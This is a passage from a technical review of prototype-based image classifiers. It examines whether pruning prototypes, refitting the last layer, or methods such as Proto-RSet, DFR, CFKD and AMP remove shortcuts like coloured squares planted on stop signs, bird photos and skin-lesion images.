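| Naive removal with retraining | 8.4 ± 0.2 | −0.6 ± 0.6 |
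| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 ± 52.4 | +0.8 ± 10.4 |

Donnelly and colleagues say that their method, Proto-RSet, needed about a fiftieth of ProtoPDebug's time, though the figure in the table is closer to a forty-fifth. The advantage is smaller when the user's time is included. A session with Proto-RSet lasted 33.6 minutes on average, and people spent nearly all of it looking at prototypes. If they spent as long on that with ProtoPDebug, a single round would take about 125 minutes. The difference still matters, especially for a doctor who would otherwise have to wait for a machine-learning specialist between rounds.

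The accuracies are harder to interpret. The validation photographs had no squares, so a network that had switched from relying on the squares to relying on the birds should have classified them more accurately than before. Instead, accuracy fell by half a point, so the edit evidently didn't improve the network's ability to recognise birds. It may still have made the network harder to mislead with a square, but checking this would require adding squares to the test photographs.

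Surprisingly, naive removal also lowered accuracy by 6.4 points on photographs without any squares. Some of the removed prototypes may have responded to the birds as well. Alternatively, removal may have lowered the affected species' scores on every picture, since these networks measured similarity by the angle between two vectors, and even a poor match can then give a prototype some activation. Adjusting the other weights would then help partly by making the species' scores comparable again.

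### When the method refuses

In the last experiment, the researchers edited a network that sorts photographs of skin lesions into seven categories. They picked out ten of its 21 prototypes that either missed the lesion or duplicated another prototype. Proto-RSet removed nine of them, and test accuracy rose from 70.4 to 71.0 per cent. It reported that every model in the set relied on the tenth, which also seemed to be confounded. When the researchers removed that prototype anyway and then repeated the other removals, accuracy fell to 57.9 per cent.

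The warning correctly predicted the loss, which Donnelly and colleagues count as a success, but such a warning doesn't show whether the prototype carries medical evidence or a very useful shortcut. As with PIP-Net's coloured patches, removing a shortcut can lower accuracy on photographs from the same collection and still be necessary before anyone uses the network in another hospital.

The researchers got around the refusal by drawing 25 more prototypes at random from patches of the training images, which gave them 46 to choose from. Nine of the new prototypes mainly showed background. The researchers removed these along with the original ten, and the resulting network of 27 prototypes matched the original accuracy.

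So the backbone contained something that could replace the tenth prototype. It might have been better evidence about the lesion, or the same background cue in the vectors of neighbouring cells. The accuracy is consistent with both. Enouen and Galhotra criticise the method for relying on random patches for new concepts. Since the backbone never changes, no choice of patches can add a feature it hasn't learned.

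### What the guarantee covers

In their abstract, Donnelly and colleagues limit Proto-RSet's guarantee of maintained accuracy to the training set, though at one point they state it without that limit. Even on the training set, the guarantee holds only as far as the quadratic approximation is accurate. Zhong and colleagues started from the same formula but then adjusted the ellipsoid, because more of the models in the unadjusted version lay outside the true Rashomon set. Proto-RSet leaves out this adjustment. The results on eighteen combinations suggest that the omission does little harm in practice, and a user can always check by computing the actual loss of the chosen last layer.

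A more serious limitation is that using the shortcut lowers the training loss. Donnelly and colleagues recognised this in the user study and raised θ to 1.2 times L\*, explaining that the training loss was a less accurate guide to performance on confounded data. That doubles the permitted rise in the loss, but the rise is still limited to a fraction of L\*, and a strong shortcut makes L\* very small. If a sticker lets the network fit its training data with a loss of 0.02, the limit is 0.024. A last layer that ignores the sticker and has a loss of 0.3 may be the better model, but it is far outside the set. Every model in the set would then either keep the sticker prototype or get much the same information from other prototypes.

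By contrast, the named prototype has a weight of exactly zero in every model that remains after the cut. This solves the problem of removed prototypes coming back during retraining, but it doesn't address the prototypes that are left.

### Prototypes 414 and 415

Removing one prototype can greatly change the weights of others in the last layer. When a user removes prototype 414 from one network in the paper, the weight of prototype 415 roughly doubles. Donnelly and colleagues describe 415 as a fairly different prototype, and they present the change as evidence that their method does more than set a few weights to zero. In another example, from a model for the least auklet, removing prototype 13 raises the weight of prototype 12 from 5.014 to 9.029.

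Neither example involves a known artifact. But suppose prototype 414 had shown a coloured square and prototype 415 the wing next to it. If the wing's vector had absorbed some of the square's colour, doubling its weight would also double the influence of that colour. The user would see the wing prototype gain importance, which would look like an improvement. The visible difference between the two patches offers little reassurance, because the transfer of weight depends on how often the prototypes are active together.

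The increase doesn't prove that a shortcut has returned either. A class that loses one of its prototypes also loses points, so its other prototypes need higher weights for it to compete with the remaining classes. The weight would rise whether a prototype detects genuine evidence or a disguised shortcut. Recording the activation of 415 with and without a square would distinguish the two cases.

The stop-sign experiment is a reason to take the possibility seriously. Gautam and colleagues deleted two prototypes and refitted the last layer, essentially hard removal, and the yellow square still decided the classification of at least half the signs. Proto-RSet might not have allowed that edit, because accuracy on signs with a square fell well below its original 100 per cent and the training loss had probably risen by more than a tenth. It would then have recommended keeping the prototypes that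 detected the square.

Donnelly and colleagues checked for remaining artifact prototypes in the networks that Proto-RSet and ProtoPDebug produced from one randomly selected user's choices. This user had found all 27 of the clearest artifact prototypes. Seven prototypes that mostly showed a square remained with Proto-RSet and 21 with ProtoPDebug. These were 0.5 and 6.3 per cent of each network's prototypes, which implies that the Proto-RSet network had about 1,400 prototypes left and the ProtoPDebug network only about 330. The user could have removed the seven as well if they had noticed them.

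This count covers only prototypes whose rectangle lies mainly on a square, so it would miss a wing prototype that also partly encodes a square's colour. The paper reports no test on photographs that include the square of the bird's own species or of another species. One could run such a test without new training by pasting the auklet's orange square onto photographs of other birds and counting how many the edited network classifies as auklets.

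## Why removal succeeds in some networks and fails in others

Disabling prototypes removed most of an artifact's influence from a skin-lesion network, while deleting them left much of it in traffic-sign networks. The researchers used different kinds of network, but they also used different training data, found the prototypes differently and took different steps after removal. The table also includes two of the bird experiments.

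| Network and artifact | Spread of the artifact | Training images that separate it from the real feature | Refitted afterwards | How the prototypes were found | Remaining influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, square on every stop sign | Beyond the two deleted prototypes | None | Last layer | Heatmaps and trial deletions | Large |
| ProtoPNet, square on relabelled stop signs | Nearly all speed-limit prototypes, according to PRP maps | Ordinary stop signs | Last layer | Heatmaps | Large |
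| PIP-Net, coloured patches on skin images | 43 flagged prototypes | Lesions of both classes without a patch | Nothing | Masks of the patches | Small |
| ProtoPDebug, squares on three bird species | Both prototypes of one species in one network | None for these species | Trained with a penalty from the start | Researchers supplied a patch for each colour | Not measured |
| Proto-RSet, squares on 100 bird species | At least 27 prototypes | None for these species | Last layer | People inspected the prototypes | Not measured |

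The skin-lesion experiment differs from the traffic-sign experiments in too many ways for the comparison to show which difference mattered most. It does show that removal can work even when a shortcut isn't confined to a few prototypes. PIP-Net used about a third of its prototypes for the coloured patches, but the masks let the researchers identify those prototypes as a group, and the remaining ones responded very little to the patches.

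In ProtoPNet, it may be harder to find a set of prototypes to keep that doesn't respond to the artifact. Schlinge and colleagues found that on an average bird photograph, 1,348 of ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes reached at least a tenth of the strongest activation, compared with 68 of PIP-Net's 858. The two counts aren't strictly comparable, because PIP-Net's prototypes compete for shares within each cell, which keeps most activations near zero. They also measure responses to birds, not artifacts. Still, if two thirds of a network's prototypes respond to a typical picture, a trace of a sticker could survive in many of them.

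Training images without the artifact probably helped removal succeed in the skin-lesion network. To tell malignant lesions from the benign ones that had no patch, the network had to learn something about lesions, which it kept after the edit. The first traffic-sign network had no training images of stop signs without a square. But such images aren't enough by themselves, because the relabelled data contained plenty of ordinary stop signs and removal still failed, even before the refit. In the network trained on that data, the square had to override the evidence for a stop sign, whereas a coloured patch only had to add points for "benign".

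Removal can also succeed without leaving a usable model. Disabling PIP-Net's prototypes for the emergency-room view of the hip left roughly half of the affected images with no evidence for either class.

### Two prototypes and a yellow square

An invented example shows how a shortcut can survive pruning and when a new last layer could get rid of it. Let s be 1 if a picture contains the yellow square and 0 if it doesn't, and let c do the same for the real feature, say the lettering of a stop sign. Pruning has already deleted the prototype that responded mainly to the square. Two others remain, with these activations:

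a₂ = 0.3s + 0.7c

a₃ = 0.4s + 0.2c

Neither is an obvious artifact prototype, though a₃ responds more to the square than to the lettering. The stop-sign score is a weighted sum of the two. The table shows three choices of weights that give the same score when the square and the lettering appear together.

| Weights for a₂ and a₃ | Stop-sign score | Lettering and square | Lettering only | Square only |
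|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and −3 | 2.2c | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 2.2 and 0 | 0.66s + 1.54c | 2.2 | 1.54 | 0.66 |
| 1.62 and 0.97 | 0.87s + 1.33c | 2.2 | 1.33 | 0.87 |

With weights of 4 and −3, the square's contributions are 1.2 and −1.2, so they cancel and only the lettering affects the output. Both activations still contain information about the square, but the last layer no longer uses it.

If every stop sign in the data has a square, refitting can find these weights only by luck. All three rows fit such data equally well, as does any other pair for which the first weight plus 0.6 times the second is 2.2. A method that penalises large weights would give the third row, which relies on the square most. Suppose a rival class scores 1.6 on every stop sign. The network in the second or third row then recognises a stop sign with a square and misses one without, although the same two activations would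 support a network that recognises both. The refitted traffic-sign network, which had a large gap between the two tests, may have had the same problem.

In this example, one stop sign without a square would be enough to determine both weights. Its score should also be 2.2, so 0.7 times the first weight plus 0.2 times the second must equal 2.2. Only 4 and −3 satisfy both equations.

The two surviving prototypes' responses are 0.3 and 0.4 to the square, and 0.7 and 0.2 to the lettering. Some weights cancel the square while keeping the lettering unless these two lists of responses are proportional. If a₃ had been 0.6s + 1.4c, it would be twice a₂, and any weights that cancelled the square would also cancel the lettering. The same condition holds for any number of surviving prototypes, so the square can be cancelled without losing the lettering if even one prototype has a different ratio of square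 response to lettering response from the others.

Nearly proportional responses are almost as bad in practice. Suppose a₃ is 0.4s + 0.9c. Cancelling the square while keeping a score of 2.2 for the lettering then requires weights of 88 and −66. If each activation varies independently by about 0.1 from picture to picture, the score varies by about 11, five times the lettering's score. With the original pair, the same variation changes the score by only 0.5.

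Cancellation needs a negative weight here, since both prototypes respond positively to the square. If a class score can use only non-negative weights, as in PIP-Net, the square has the least influence when the score relies entirely on a₂, and even then it contributes 30 per cent of the score on a sign with a square. The score is free of the square only if it uses prototypes that don't respond to it, which is why thorough removal matters so much in PIP-Net. However, the prediction depends on the difference between class scores, so the square can still cancel between two classes, for example with a weight of 4 on a₂ for "stop sign" and a weight of 3 on a₃ for "speed limit".

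Either solution makes the explanation harder to understand. A user would see a piece of a stop sign counting against "stop sign" or in favour of "speed limit", just as a picture of a zero counted against "zero" in the digit network. The explanation would be faithful to the score, and the network would no longer depend on the square, but few people could tell from the pictures why the weights made sense.

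Real activations aren't this linear. ProtoPNet takes the best-matching cell and passes its distance through a logarithm, and a square can change how strongly a prototype responds to the lettering. Suppose the square weakens a₂'s response, so that a₂ = 0.3s + 0.7c − 0.5sc. Weights of 4 and 2 now give a stop sign 3.2 points with or without the square, but a square on a speed-limit sign adds 2.0 points for "stop sign". Weights of 4 and −3 prevent that error, but a stop sign with a square then scores only 0.2. Removing the square's effect on both signs would generally take a third prototype. Real signs also vary in size, angle and light, which adds further conditions, so exact cancellation is unlikely and the best one can expect is that the square keeps a small influence.

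### Refitting where the shortcut fails

In 2022, Kirichenko and colleagues turned this idea into a method called Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR). It keeps an ordinary trained network and refits only the last layer on images in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, explain that DFR assumes the backbone has learned the real features despite the contaminated data, and the last layer merely gives the shortcut too much weight.

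The balanced set contains equally many images from each of four groups: each class with the artifact and each class without it. The smallest group therefore limits the size of the set. In their experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues used a balanced set a quarter as large as the training set. They recommend using images that the network hasn't been trained on.

A fully balanced set of skin lesion images would need malignant images with a coloured patch. The collection has none, so researchers would have to paste the patches in.

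Delzer and Bender tested DFR and four other corrections under much harder conditions than the original experiments. In those experiments, even the small groups usually had several hundred images. Delzer and Bender trained ResNet-18 classifiers, without prototypes, on tasks that included recognising smiles in photographs with a watermark and detecting cancer in tissue images from two hospitals with different colouring. In the most contaminated versions, the shortcut agreed with the label in 98 per cent of images. Each of the two groups that broke this pattern had only 8 of the 800 training images and 2 of the 200 validation images.

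If the smallest of the four groups has 8 images, a fully balanced set drawn from the training data has only 32. A ResNet-18 passes 512 features to its last layer, so many weightings fit those 32 images perfectly, and some of them still use the shortcut. The same problem arose with the contaminated stop signs, though the cause here is too little data rather than too little variety. A prototype network may do better because it has fewer weights to fit. With two classes and ten prototypes per class, it has 20 activations to weight, so a few dozen images constrain the weights more. But those 20 activations may have lost real features that an ordinary network's 512 still contain.

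Two validation images are also too few to choose between settings, since accuracy on their group can only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent. Delzer and Bender conclude that selecting models and tuning the methods are therefore unreliable. They also found it hard to obtain the group labels most of the methods require. People often can't label every image, and SpRAy, the clustering method that Gautam and colleagues used for comparison, had trouble with complex features and very small groups.

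Overall, the methods based on explanations did better than DFR and Group DRO, which concentrates training on the group with the highest loss. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) was the most consistent. It uses an image generator to alter a picture just enough to change the network's prediction, and a teacher then judges whether the true class has changed as well. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the altered picture to the training data under its original label.

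CFKD could therefore create the missing examples for the first traffic-sign network. Changing that network's prediction for a stop sign would probably mean erasing the square, and the teacher would still label the picture a stop sign. This would produce a stop sign without a square, which the training data never contained. Of the methods compared, only CFKD works when both groups that break the pattern are empty. However, the experiment had only two classes, and Delzer and Bender warn that with many classes the number of altered pictures could become unmanageable.

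Another method, P-ClArC, estimates the direction in which an artifact shifts the network's internal vectors and removes the component along that direction from every image's vector. In the invented example, the square shifts the two activations in the direction (0.3, 0.4), and removing this component leaves the combination 4a₂ − 3a₃, up to scale. It also shortens the lettering's vector by about 40 per cent, because the lettering's direction overlaps with the square's. Delzer and Bender point out that the method preserves performance on clean images only if the two directions are nearly at right angles. If training continues, the layers before the removal have to stay frozen, or they may learn to encode the artifact in a new direction.

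### What pruning actually removes

Other studies have examined pruning without planting an artifact, mostly by looking at ProtoPNet's automatic rule for deleting background prototypes. *ProtoPShare* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2020) concluded that around 30 per cent of the prototypes the rule deleted showed significant parts of the object. A sparrow's eye, for example, resembles the eyes of other sparrows, so its nearest patches may well come from several species, which triggers the rule.

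Schlinge and colleagues applied the rule to four networks for each of several image collections. On birds, it removed about 108 of 2,000 prototypes, and average accuracy fell from 70.2 to 69.1 per cent. On cars, it removed about 175 of 1,960, and accuracy fell from 82.6 to 81.8 per cent. These drops are similar to or smaller than the variation between training runs. On the bird photographs, the pruned networks' prototypes covered nearly as much background as before, so the rule hadn't consistently removed the prototypes it was meant to. The researchers trained their networks differently from the original paper and got accuracies 5 to 10 points lower, which may have made the prototypes worse.

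Rymarczyk and colleagues recommend merging similar prototypes instead of deleting them. Their method measures similarity by comparing activations over all the training images:

similarity of p and q = 1 / sum over images of (activation of p − activation of q)²

After a merger, one prototype serves both classes and the method adds the weights. Merging reduced a ResNet-34 network from 2,000 prototypes to 400 while keeping an accuracy of 74.7 per cent. Even merging random pairs worked surprisingly well until half of the prototypes were gone, which suggests considerable redundancy. This redundancy is useful when the repeated information is about birds, but it would also protect a shortcut from removal.

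Contaminated data could make this measure unreliable. Suppose a prototype for the square has activations of 6 and 5 on two stop signs and 0 and 0 on two other signs, while a prototype for the lettering has activations of 5, 5, 0 and 1 on the same signs. The squared differences add up to 2, so the similarity is 0.5, and the method might merge the two prototypes. Adding one stop sign without a square, on which the square prototype has an activation of 0 and the lettering prototype 5, lowers the similarity to 0.04. Without such a sign, the method has little basis for distinguishing the artifact from the real feature.

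Rymarczyk and colleagues also compared what to retrain after each round of merging. Refitting only the last layer gave the 74.7 per cent accuracy. Retraining the prototypes as well gave 65.9 per cent, and retraining the prototypes and the backbone gave 63.6 per cent. The test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, so the comparison doesn't show whether refitting brings a shortcut back. This matters because people will be tempted by the higher accuracy to refit the last layer after removing a shortcut too.

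### Keeping the prototypes apart

If spare copies are part of the problem, one could train the network so that no prototype copies another. Several methods penalize similar prototypes. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *This Looks Distinctly Like That* that such penalties are too weak because ordinary training pushes prototypes of the same class together. They call the result prototype collapse.

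Jia and colleagues base their explanation on neural collapse, in which images of the same class get nearly identical internal vectors. Earlier research found this pattern late in the training of ordinary classifiers. If every cell in every picture of a sparrow had the same vector, the best position for all ten sparrow prototypes would be that vector. Jia and colleagues don't measure how close trained prototype networks come to this limit, but severe duplication did occur in Wolf and colleagues' X-ray network.

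Complete collapse would also be the worst case for refitting. If the cells showing the square and the cells showing the lettering had the same vector, every prototype would respond to both equally, so no weights could cancel the response to one and keep the response to the other.

The method of Jia and colleagues, Adaptive Manifold Prototypes (AMP), forces the prototypes of a class to be orthonormal, which means that each vector has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. After every training step, the algorithm restores this arrangement, so two prototypes can't become the same. The class score is

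score = sum over prototypes of σ · max over cells of (u · f)²

where u is the prototype, f is a cell's vector and u · f is their dot product. The weight σ is never negative, and training reduces it to zero for prototypes the class doesn't need. Two further penalties favour heatmaps that are compact and don't overlap.

With a ResNet-50 backbone, AMP classified 88.4 per cent of bird photographs correctly with the orthonormal constraint and 85.2 per cent without it. The constraint also improved a score for how quickly the prediction changes as pixels are deleted, from 4.95 to 3.45 (lower is better). But the researchers had cropped the photographs to the birds and cars, which removed much of the background, and they planted no artifact, so the experiment doesn't show whether distinct prototypes rely less on shortcuts.

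There is no mathematical reason why they should. The two prototypes in the invented example could be orthonormal, with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the square adds (0.3, 0.4) to a cell's vector and the lettering adds (0.7, 0.2), the dot products are exactly a₂ and a₃, so both prototypes respond to the square even though they are orthogonal. The constraint rules out duplicate prototypes, but it doesn't force the artifact to line up with a single prototype. AMP's non-negative weights would also make it harder to cancel what remains.

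Measurements on trained networks also suggest that separating prototypes does not by itself prevent shortcuts. A prototype for grass can be quite distinct from one for a cow's head and still be a shortcut. Schlinge and colleagues found that PIP-Net's prototypes were almost perfectly separated in location, much more so than ProtoPNet's, but its heatmaps covered more background than ProtoPNet's on the bird photographs. In the examples from two collections of animal photographs, PIP-Net's prototypes also focused more on the background.

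*Mitigating Shortcut Learning* (Anilkumar Girija, Hoemann and colleagues, September 2026) tested a shortcut with no specific location in the image, the tendency of image classifiers to rely on texture more than shape. The researchers trained networks to recognise ten kinds of object, then showed them pictures that combined the shape of an unfamiliar kind with the texture of a familiar one, such as an elephant with a cat's fur. The table gives the percentage of these pictures that each network classified by texture.

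| Network | Classified by texture |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 70.3 |
| ResNet-50 with a texture penalty | 56.7 |
| Prototype network without the penalty | 73.4 |
| Prototype network with the penalty | 40.5 |

The network's general objective includes a term that pushes prototypes of the same class towards right angles to one another. Without the texture penalty, the prototype network was fooled about as often as an ordinary one. This is only weak evidence that distinct prototypes don't help, because this version was taken from the first ten rounds of training, when the backbone was frozen, and the paper doesn't specify whether the term was already active.

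The texture penalty works on the backbone. During training, the researchers blur some pictures, add noise to others or change their colours, and a small extra network predicts which alteration they used. The backbone is adjusted to make the prediction harder, which discourages it from passing on fine texture. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by only 0.9 points. The lower rate of texture errors suggests that changing the features that reach the prototypes can matter more than rearranging the prototypes, though the network still relied on texture in two fifths of the difficult pictures.

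Distinct prototypes would still help with removal. If one prototype represents only the artifact and the others barely respond to the artifact, deleting that prototype is enough. Training AMP on the stop signs would show how often this happens.

### Inserting and deleting the artifact

To find out whether a shortcut is gone, researchers must change only the artifact. They need two versions of each photograph, one with the artifact and one without, for the affected class and the other classes. They then compare the predictions before removal, after removal and after refitting.

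Inserting and deleting the artifact catch different errors. A network might classify any sign as a stop sign if it has either a square or the right lettering. Deleting the square from a stop sign then does no harm, but inserting one on a speed-limit sign causes an error. Another network might require both the square and the lettering. Inserting a square on a speed-limit sign wouldn't cause an error, but the network would miss every stop sign without one. Either test alone would miss the fault in one of these networks.

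The activations should be recorded too, because they show where any remaining influence comes from. For a class score that is a weighted sum, the effect of inserting the artifact is exactly

change in score = sum over prototypes of weight × (activation with artifact − activation without)

In the first invented example, inserting the square raises the two activations by 0.3 and 0.4. With weights of 2.2 and 0, this changes the score by 0.66. With weights of 4 and −3, the score doesn't change, which shows that the network doesn't currently use the square. But because the activations still rise, a later refit could use it again.

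It is therefore worth refitting the last layer on the original contaminated images, to test whether the network can easily return to the shortcut, and separately on balanced images, to test whether the remaining prototypes contain enough real evidence to replace the shortcut.

Deletion needs a control, just as pasting does, because erasing an artifact may leave a blurred area that itself affects the network's prediction. Erasing an equally large area elsewhere would measure this side effect. The number of photographs also matters, because if none of 300 predictions changes, the true rate of change could still be about 1 per cent.

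The published removal experiments cover only parts of this test. Gautam and colleagues came closest, comparing stop signs with and without the square at all three stages, but they didn't report putting squares on other signs.

When a shortcut can't be inserted or deleted, such as the viewing angle of an X-ray, one can compare accuracy across the four groups, as Delzer and Bender do. They report the average accuracy over the groups and the accuracy of the worst group. Most of their test sets have between 400 and 4,850 images in each group. Because the groups contain different images, a gap in accuracy between them may partly reflect how difficult the images are.
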